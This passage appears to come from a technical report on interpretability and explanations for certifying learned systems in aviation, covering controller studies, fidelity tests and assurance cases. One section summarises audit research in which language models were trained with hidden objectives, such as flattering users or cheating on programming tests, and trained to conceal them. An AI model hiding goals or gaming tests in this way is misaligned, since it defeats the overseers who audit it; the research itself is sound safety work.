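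Smaller studies suggest where explanations do help. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched two agents handle simulated traffic. Hawk followed rules and Falcon optimised the plans of many aircraft together, so the study did not test explanations of a neural network. The display marked the other aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. These marks helped the controllers see that Hawk was too cautious, because it treated a faster aircraft as relevant when it was gaining on another by only 12 knots. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but "a lot to interpret".

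The controllers judged both agents by the standards they would apply to a colleague, and often found that the agents fell short. They trusted an agent less when it repeated a mistake, and an agent could be safe and transparent without earning their trust. These findings are preliminary and no effects were measured, but they describe appropriate reliance better than many of the numerical studies do. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, had concluded in an earlier study of British controllers at work that informal sharing of knowledge among colleagues matters as much as formal training. If so, controllers may learn a new system's weaknesses from colleagues before they learn them from its display.

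TRUSTY, a SESAR project on remote towers, aims to adjust its explanations to the operator. Its prototype analyses camera images and radio calls to warn of hazards such as a vehicle on the runway. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes the last trial, a set of simulations with 17 expert controllers in March 2025. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the system estimates workload, stress and vigilance from brain activity and skin conductance, with the aim of adjusting how much the display explains. The technology is still at a low level of readiness, and CORDIS describes real-time adaptation as work for later projects. An authority would have to approve every version of the display that the system could show, which could multiply the number of tests the applicant has to run.

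### What pilots ask for

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) say in their December 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, that AI should only offer a pilot options, never a fixed outcome. The pilot should be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in each. The pilot should then decide which to take, if any, and be able to override any automation that acts on the options. The associations also want a reliable way to reconstruct what the system showed a person at any time.

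They argue that pilots, controllers and maintenance staff should have as much understanding and control as their responsibility implies, as long as they answer for the results of decisions made with AI. This is a strong argument, and MCAS illustrates it well. They also reject attempts to promote trust as a kind of branding. They think trust should result from transparency, certification and training, and should be in proportion to what the system can do, which is close to what Lee and See mean by calibration.

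The demand for options is harder to defend as a general rule. Today's collision-avoidance equipment issues instructions to climb or descend that a pilot must follow within seconds, so a menu of options would be dangerous. The controllers in ARTIMATION valued a single solution most when conflicts were complicated. Options also don't prevent over-reliance, since a hurried pilot can take the first one listed. The demand makes more sense for decisions that allow some time, such as where to divert.

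ECA and IFALPA also say that a pilot must be able to understand and verify how the AI reached its output. In clear weather, a pilot can verify that a box on the screen contains a runway by looking out of the window, but understanding how the network found the runway may be impossible. The reliance experiments suggest that verification is more valuable if a pilot can have only one of the two.

### Making people check, and what it costs

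The most direct remedy for over-reliance is to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways of doing this with 199 online participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrate content. In one version, people made a decision before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they had to click to see it. All the suggestions came with explanations.

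Taken together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation, but did not eliminate the problem. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an applicant who chose a display by asking pilots which one they liked could choose the one that made them least careful.

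A second remedy is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, mostly using mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a difficult answer much easier to check. They had little effect when checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze. This may explain many of the disappointing results elsewhere. For example, people given a list of the features that led a network to call a review positive still have to read the review to check the answer.

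On this view, the enlarged picture that Cima and colleagues proposed for their aircraft detector is a good explanation because it lets the pilot check a detection immediately. But to find aircraft the detector missed, the pilot would still have to repeat its search.

A third approach provides explanations outside live operations, when people can use them. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes an agent that records, step by step, how it resolved each conflict. Controllers and instructors can replay the record after a training session and judge whether the agent chose as an expert would. Its designers keep this detail off the screen in routine operations because it would add to the controller's mental load. Participants in ARTIMATION also thought the fuller displays would be more useful in training and planning than in live control. The drawback is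 that operators must remember, during live control, what they learned in training about the system's weaknesses.

Operators differ greatly in how much delay they can accept. A radiologist could record an opinion before seeing the program's answer, though this would slow the reading list. An air traffic controller might do so for a conflict ten minutes away, but not for one two minutes away. A pilot in the last seconds before landing has no time for even a short enforced wait. The check would have to come from elsewhere, such as a second sensor that works on a different principle, or a rule agreed before the approach that the crew will go around if the detector and the instruments disagree.

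## What engineers need, and what technical fidelity measures

When the runway detector misses the runway in forty test images, an engineer has to work out whether the misses share a cause, whether that cause lies in the images, the labels or the network, and later whether a repair removed it. An explanation helps only if it accurately describes the network. If a saliency map wrongly points to low sun as the cause, the engineer may spend months collecting sunset images that don't fix the problem.

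### Measuring fidelity

Engineers must test an explanation's fidelity by checking a prediction derived from it, because no one can determine fidelity by inspecting the weights. For example, if the detector relies on the painted stripes at the runway's end, its score should fall when engineers remove the stripes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) found that researchers had no consistent formal definition of fidelity and that their tests often measured different things.

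In the simplest case, the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree that imitates the network. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network. A tree that agrees with the detector on 95% of images could still disagree with it on all forty misses.

For feature attribution, a deletion test checks whether the inputs with high scores matter. Let F(x) be the network's output for image x, let S be the set of inputs with the highest scores, and let x′ be a baseline that supplies neutral replacement values, such as a black image. The test measures the drop

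D(S) = F(x) − F(x with the inputs in S set to their values in x′)

A large drop supports the attribution. A companion test keeps the inputs in S and replaces all the others. If the output then hardly falls, S was enough to produce it.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out a weakness in deletion tests. Altering part of a photograph can produce an image unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may fall for that reason alone. They found that every empirical test they could think of could not separate the effects of unusual test images, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

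They therefore started from properties that an attribution method ought to have. One of these is completeness, which means that the scores a₁ to aₙ add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

Their own method, integrated gradients, is complete. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input along the way:

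aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The whole path matters because an output can level off. For example, a network with one input might have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the slope there is zero, so a plain gradient gives the input a score of 0, even though the input caused the entire output. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1.

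Neither deletion nor completeness can check a claim about the inside of a network, such as "these units detect runway markings". For that, researchers use activation patching. They record the activity h of those units on one image, run the network on another, and overwrite the units with the recorded values. The effect is

F(x) − F(x with h set to its value for the other image)

If the claim is right, overwriting the units with their activity from an image without a runway should lower the score.

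### A detector with three inputs

Suppose a toy detector reads three numbers between 0 and 1: the clarity of the runway's edge lines (x₁), the clarity of its stripes (x₂) and the brightness of the surrounding ground (x₃). Training has left it with

F = 0.6·x₁·x₂ + 0.3·x₃

and it reports a runway when F is at least 0.7. The ground should be irrelevant, so the last term is a fault. For a clear runway on bright ground (1, 1, 1), the output is 0.9 and the detector is right. For the same runway on dark ground (1, 1, 0), the output is 0.6 and the detector misses it.

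The engineer applies integrated gradients to the bright image, first with an all-dark baseline. The output's sensitivity to x₁ is 0.6·x₂, which rises from 0 to 0.6 along the path and averages 0.3. The same holds for x₂, and the sensitivity to x₃ is 0.3 throughout. Each input therefore scores 0.3. The engineer then tries a baseline with bright ground and no runway. The ground is now the same in the baseline and the image, so its score falls to zero.

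| Baseline | F(x′) | Edge lines | Stripes | Ground | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dark (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Bright ground, no runway (0, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

All three rows are complete and correct for the same network and image, yet the second hides the fault. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline whose output is near zero, which here means the dark one. But a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, so it could hide a detector's reliance on shadows or tyre marks. If the scores are averaged over several baselines, the fault looks smaller but is still visible. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the completeness formula for such averages.

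Deletion gives different numbers again. Setting either the edge lines or the stripes to 0 lowers the output by 0.6, and setting the ground to 0 lowers it by 0.3. The three drops add up to 1.5, which is more than the whole output, because the two markings count only as a pair and removing either one removes the pair's full contribution. Deleting the ground also reveals the miss, since the remaining 0.6 is below the threshold. Patching works too. If the engineer overwrites the product x₁·x₂ with 0, its value from an image without a runway, the output falls to 0.3.

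Two complete methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the input of 1, which limits the output. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change from baseline to actual value, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

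They also argued that integrated gradients was in some respects the only method with the right properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to those claims, but that the method is unique under other sets of conditions. For an engineer, an attribution score means little unless it is reported with its baseline and method.

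### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects how the model reached its output, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason for it. A plausible but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because the judge would consider reasoning that the model never used.

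They also show why good results with users do not prove fidelity. A tool meant to explain a model's answers could highlight random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would perform better with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

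They advise keeping human judgement out of fidelity tests, including human labels for the parts of an input that a model ought to use. This suits engineers because a fault is often a failure to use those parts. An engineer may stop searching for a fault when a saliency map highlights the runway, because the map looks right. But a faithful map that highlights the grass may be the most useful one the engineer sees, even though it looks wrong.

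A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to measure the faithfulness of explanations that language models wrote, and had another model, GPT-4o, rate their plausibility. The two measures were positively correlated across models, but the sample was small. Even with a larger sample, an engineer could not use this correlation to decide whether to believe a particular explanation.

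Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation method to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose some detail. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. This fits certification, where an applicant already divides the ODD into conditions. For instance, an engineer who finds that an attribution method passes deletion tests on clear nights but fails them in fog could use it only for clear nights.

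### Checking the method before the model

Cima and colleagues advise that a network's saliency maps must change when its weights are randomised, which matches a test that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The weights hold what a network has learned, so a map that stays the same when they are randomised cannot help anyone debug the network. The researchers replaced the weights of image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output back towards the image, and compared the maps from each step with the originals. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

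Plain gradients and GradCAM, which measures sensitivity at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a model.

The positive and negative scores from integrated gradients stopped correlating with the original scores almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible in the map, because the formula multiplies each sensitivity by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Someone judging the map by eye could have mistaken a broken network for a working one.

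*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's results depend on the images. In a modified version, where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. Researchers have kept using the checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to networks that locate objects in images, which is closer to the runway detector's job. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the weight test on a newer type of image classifier. However, a method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a method that scrambled the image according to the weights would pass, because new weights would scramble it differently.

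### Faults that nobody suspects

The wolf classifier that had learned to use snow is often cited in favor of saliency maps, but anyone who sees a picture of a wolf in snow can guess what to check. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help when the engineer has no such guess. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class as a misleading signal. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if every such percentage was below 10%.

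When the engineer knew about the tag, the attribution methods did reasonably well. On the hand X-rays, their maps for the faulty network had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But the maps for a sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly suspect a sound network. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on the blurred background.

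The result for an unknown signal is harder to interpret. On hand X-rays without a tag, the maps from the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the fault had changed the maps. But an engineer usually has no sound network to compare with the faulty one, and nothing in the faulty network's maps would indicate a tag that was absent from the image.

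A user study tested the point more directly. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some of them about possible misleading signals. The median ratings for faulty classifiers were:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
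| SmoothGrad (a saliency map averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (a test for a concept that the user names) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more hesitant even without a warning, lowering the median from 4 to 3. But only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. This makes sense because TCAV can test only for concepts that somebody has thought of.

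*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown signals after all. It evaluates each method by how much its explanations of faulty models differ from its explanations of sound ones. This fairly tests whether an explanation contains a trace of the fault, but an engineer with only one network would still have to recognise the trace.

### Misreading an accurate chart

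Engineers can also overlook a fault that an explanation shows plainly. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had tampered with the data, for example by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38. This change imitated a common way of filling in missing values and produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

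Six of the participants used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve for each input. A plot of each curve serves as the explanation and shows exactly what the model computes from that input. The other five used SHAP, a popular method that divides credit for a more complex model's output among its inputs.

Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six common problems in the study, although the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and one noticed that three categories of government worker were duplicates. Even so, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

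Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for use. Across all versions, about two thirds of respondents considered the model ready. People who saw the additive model read the charts more accurately than people who saw SHAP.

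Participants had a short time with an unfamiliar dataset, while a certification engineer would have months and a formal list of requirements. That should help, because under a requirement such as "income must vary smoothly with age", the spike would count as a failure rather than just an oddity. This also suggests that engineers should write down what they expect an explanation to show before they look at it.

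### Finding planted defects

Recent tests have mostly used language models and a more demanding format, in which researchers train a defect into a model and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who know the answer can't take part again.

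Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. The agent questions a model, then makes ten guesses about its defect. The researchers built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or writing programs that cheat on tests, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent always had an ordinary chat interface, and the researchers varied its extra tool. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

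With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI to write many varied openings of texts for the model to continue, without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

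One of the internal tools was the sparse autoencoder, which has attracted much of the recent interest in interpretability. It is a second network that rewrites the activity h inside a model as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here each d is a pattern, each f is its strength, and most strengths are zero for any given input. Researchers then give the patterns labels such as "programming contest" or "criticism of government". An engineer can test an autoencoder's fidelity by putting the reconstructed activity back into the model and measuring how much the output changes.

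In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models, though they helped in particular cases. For one group of models that secretly opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it, because the autoencoder's labels mentioned regulation and led the agent to ask the right questions. But two tools that didn't use the model's internals reached 15 of 16.

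The agent also failed to use good evidence. In the models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found patterns for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool may produce accurate information without helping anyone reach the right conclusion. The data scientists who missed the spike at age 38 had the same difficulty.

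### Defects that nobody planted

A planted defect may be easier to find than a natural one, because the narrow training that creates it can leave clear traces inside a model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for natural defects instead. An automated investigator read a model's answers to real users' requests, picked out odd behaviour and edited the requests to find the cause.

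In one case, a model gave the wrong answer in 26 of 30 attempts to state the range of numbers that a short program could return. Two quantities in the program were named "max" and "min", although the program did not use them that way. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The investigator could tell from this edit, without looking inside the model, that the names had misled it.

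The researchers turned thousands of these experiments into a test of interpretability methods. Another AI agent saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language. None of the three improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for both models tested and for predictors from three companies. Karvonen had also led the work on one of the newer tools, so the negative result did not come from a competitor.

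The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but seldom connected the two. One tool's descriptions made an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other methods that intervene on a model, because these could come close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore evidence against reading a model's internal activity, but it does not show whether changing that activity would have helped.

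Sparse autoencoders have also had limited success in controlling language models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites the AxBench benchmark, in which simple instructions and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering what a model writes. The paper recommends judging interpretability methods by the decisions they make possible and comparing them with these simple alternatives.

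These results come from language models, and a network that finds runways might be easier or harder to explain, but the same comparison applies. An engineer who suspects that the ground's brightness makes the network miss runways can darken the ground in a thousand images and count the misses. An interpretability method is worth using if it suggests an experiment that the engineer would not have thought of.

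### What fidelity contributes to a repair

Suppose the engineer of the toy detector notices that it misses runways on dark ground. The quickest repair is to lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.55. The detector then finds a clear runway on dark ground, which scores 0.6, and would pass the tests it failed before. But it still relies on the brightness of the ground. When the edge lines are slightly worn (x₁ = 0.8), the runway scores 0.78 on bright ground, so the detector finds it, but only 0.48 on dark ground, so the detector misses it.

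The engineer could have seen the problem from a faithful attribution with a suitable baseline, because the ground's score would still be 0.3 after the threshold changed. Instead of changing the threshold, the engineer could retrain the network on images in which the ground's brightness varies independently of the runway. If this produced F = 0.9·x₁·x₂, the ground's score would fall to zero, and the worn runway would pass the original threshold with an output of 0.72 on any ground.

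When an attribution shows high fidelity on a deletion test, the engineer knows only that changing those inputs in that way changes the output by the measured amount, for those images and that version of the network. This can still let the engineer tell a repair that removes a cause from one that only hides it.

The guarantee covers only the images in the test, and it lapses when retraining changes the weights. It also doesn't establish whether a dependence is a fault. The attribution shows that the ground affects the output, but the engineer needs a requirement, or knowledge of runways, to conclude that it should not. Fidelity doesn't ensure that the engineer will notice the problem either, as the study of data scientists found.

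### Use in industry

Some evidence suggests that explanations help engineers repair training data. Orgad and colleagues cite work that found mislabelled examples using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model. In a 2025 project on robot learning, Agia and colleagues used influence functions to remove harmful demonstrations and achieved leading results with 33% of the original data. This use is attractive for a learned system because better data can improve the network even if the engineer never finds out exactly what it had learned, and because the improvement also shows up in ordinary tests.

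Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, interviewed 36 people at Siemens, start-ups, technical associations and research institutes, including safety and certification engineers. Interviewees valued explanation methods for finding errors and for working with specialists in the field to spot wrong labels and biased data. But they thought that safety engineers mostly did not know these methods, and that no explanation could establish a safety claim on its own. The interviews record opinions, mostly about factory automation, and do not measure how many faults the methods found.

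Published evidence from aviation is thinner. Daedalean, the company behind the aircraft detector that Cima and colleagues analysed, has worked with the avionics manufacturers Honeywell and Avidyne to bring learned systems to market. But it is hard to find a public account of an interpretability method revealing a fault in a certified perception network that ordinary testing had missed. In the traffic cone case, the false detections showed that something was wrong, and the proposed analysis of the network's activity would have come afterwards, to help explain them.

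Manufacturers may have better examples that they keep private. A convincing example would report how many faults engineers found with and without the method, how long each search took, and whether the repairs also worked on new images.

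## What certifying authorities and accident investigators need

An engineer who doubts an explanation can run another experiment on the network, but a certification authority mostly sees evidence that the applicant has chosen and prepared. The authority must decide whether that evidence supports a claim about every flight the system will make. An accident investigator works backwards from one event. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* makes a similar distinction between projects that must be able to explain an accident after it happens and projects that can't permit any accident and need people to be able to predict what the model will do.

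### Giving an explanation a place in a safety case

A saliency map in an applicant's file is evidence only once someone states which claim it supports. Ward and Habli (2020) provide a reusable argument for this purpose in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They use Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out a safety argument as a network of boxes containing claims, the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones, the evidence, and the context in which a claim holds.

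The top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The applicant has to fill in each of these terms. The "model" may be one network, part of it or the whole system. "Interpretable" may mean that people can follow the model itself or that a separate method explains its outputs. The "context" consists of a setting, a time and an audience. Three smaller claims support the top one:

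- The method is right. It gives the kind of explanation that the top claim needs, and it is faithful enough to the model.
- The context is right. The explanation reaches the right people at the right time, in a place where they can use it.
- The format is right. Those people can understand the explanation, and it is relevant to them.

Fidelity is therefore necessary but covers only half of the first claim. Ward and Habli also cite research in which high-fidelity explanations misled people. Such explanations may not capture causes, very different ones may fit the model equally well, and a small change in the input can change the explanation greatly.

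Ward and Habli's worked example is a system from DeepMind that diagnoses retinal disease. One network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians normally work in the same order, so they can inspect the map alongside each diagnosis. Ward and Habli consider this explanation faithful by definition because it shows the system's actual structure, although nobody has interpreted either network.

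This is correct, but it proves less than an authority might assume. A clinician can see that the first network has mislabelled a patch of fluid, but not why, or which parts of the map led the second network to its diagnosis. The example's evidence that the map's format suits clinicians is the map itself. A stricter authority would want a trial of whether clinicians can use the map to catch wrong diagnoses.

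### The argument for a runway detector

Suppose an applicant claims that its runway detector relies on the runway's markings, and not on the surroundings, during daylight approaches. The audience is the authority's software specialist, who examines the claim in a design review before approval. Ward and Habli's pattern could then lead to requirements like these:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What would undermine it |
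|---|---|---|
| The method suits the claim | Results from the whole daylight part of the ODD | A few explained images, with no reason to think them typical |
| The method is faithful | Altering the markings changes the score as the explanation predicts | A result that appears only with one convenient baseline |
| The time and setting are right | The specialist receives the network, images and tools early enough to rerun the tests | A set of slides at the final meeting |
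| The audience and format are right | Specialists find faults planted in similar detectors | Specialists approve a faulty detector because its maps look sensible |

The planted faults in the last row would be a useful test because the data scientists overlooked an obvious spike even though the chart was accurate. Ward and Habli do not prescribe this test.

Even if convincing, all this evidence would show only that the specialist could understand what the detector relies on. The applicant would still have to connect that understanding to a hazard, for instance by arguing that a detector that used the surroundings could miss runways at unfamiliar airports. Ward and Habli tell developers to ask first why a project needs interpretability, but they leave linking safety properties more closely to explanations for later work.

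Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, supply part of that link for a system that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. They placed the results of explanation methods in a safety argument to show where each contributes. They concluded that the methods are valuable but cannot establish safety by themselves.

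In a companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence Explainability* (2021), McDermid, Jia and colleagues add that an explanation of a model should accompany an explanation of the human decisions behind it. The explanation of those decisions seems especially useful to a certifying authority. For example, a reviewer may learn more from an applicant's reasons for leaving snow-covered runways out of the training data than from any explanation of the finished network.

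### Proving that an explanation is correct

Delseny and colleagues thought that a precise and correct explanation could give an authority a proper understanding of a design. They warned in 2021 that methods for proving correctness were lacking, and suggested reconstructing a causal model or attaching a measure of confidence to each explanation as possible remedies. They left open how much explanation is needed for certification and when an explanation is acceptable.

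Older tests, such as deletion and weight randomisation, can prove an explanation wrong, and researchers have since added tests that use planted faults. An authority can reject an explanation that fails these tests, but there is still no agreed set of tests that would oblige it to accept one.

An accepted test would be particularly useful for finding behaviour that nobody asked for. Tambon and colleagues describe the FAA's Overarching Properties, a proposed alternative to DO-178C. An applicant would have to show that the intended behaviour is correctly defined, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else in the implementation has no unacceptable effect on safety. Tracing cannot find these additions in a network, so an interpretability method is one of the few ways to look for them directly. But Tambon and colleagues note that the properties lack a clear checklist, which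 makes them harder to enforce, and that the approach did not seem to be widely used by 2021.

### Approval on test results alone

Some researchers think that authorities should not ask for explanations at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also adopted treatments based on plausible theories that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this unreliable, careful measurement of accuracy protects patients better than an explanation does.

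*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) recommends thorough validation, including on data from elsewhere, over explanations of individual decisions. A heat map may highlight the part of a chest X-ray that contains pneumonia, but it does not show whether the network responded to the pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for. The paper accepts that explanation methods can help developers and auditors study a model as a whole.

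Their argument is strong where an authority can count failures. To show with 95% confidence that a program misses fewer than 1 in 100 collapsed lungs, a tester needs 299 cases without a miss. A group of hospitals could collect these fairly quickly, and a misleading heat map would add nothing to the result. The comparison with drugs is weaker, because aspirin's chemistry is the same in every hospital, while a network may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner. London could reply that such changes justify more testing rather than more explanation.

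### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin agrees that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of inputs is wrong about the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which inputs those are. Delseny and colleagues mention a similar argument, that a sufficiently complete causal account of a network could replace the network.

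Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences. It predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that some American courts use.

The best evidence for her position may be a case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015). Models trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, so ordinary testing would have scored the model higher for learning it. Doctors could see the pattern in a readable model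 and remove it.

Readable models work best on tables of meaningful inputs such as age and blood pressure. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but people must still trust the network's measure of similarity. Published runway detectors that are both readable and as accurate as an ordinary network are hard to find. One of Rudin's milder proposals would still work in aviation. Anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how well a readable model performed, and the authority could then ask why that model was not good enough.

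### Three billion hours

Testing alone becomes impractical when failures have to be extremely rare. For large aeroplanes, safety guidance puts the limit for a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flight hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ must fly until this chance is no more than 5%:

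e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

The last column of this table assumes 100 test aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year:

| Severity of failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

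One failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Strictly, retraining the network would mean restarting the test. Simulated flights are much quicker, but the applicant would have to show that the simulator reproduces the conditions in which the detector fails, including those nobody has anticipated.

Conventional software has the same problem, as Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Authorities deal with it by accepting other evidence, such as requirements, reviews and traces. Much of this evidence is missing for a neural network, so an authority that approved one on test results alone would be requiring less evidence than it does for ordinary code. London, like Ghassemi and colleagues, was writing about medicine, where their argument is far more convincing because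 the acceptable failure rates are usually much higher.

Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose an aircraft has two detectors and each fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that takes 300,000 hours of testing per detector to confirm. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But if one in every 1,000 failures has a cause that defeats both detectors, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Two networks trained on overlapping images could easily share such a cause.

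### Whether explanations can make up the difference

An interpretability method might help find shared causes of failure. If it showed that both detectors relied on the brightness of the ground, engineers could fix the fault without waiting for both to fail on the same approach.

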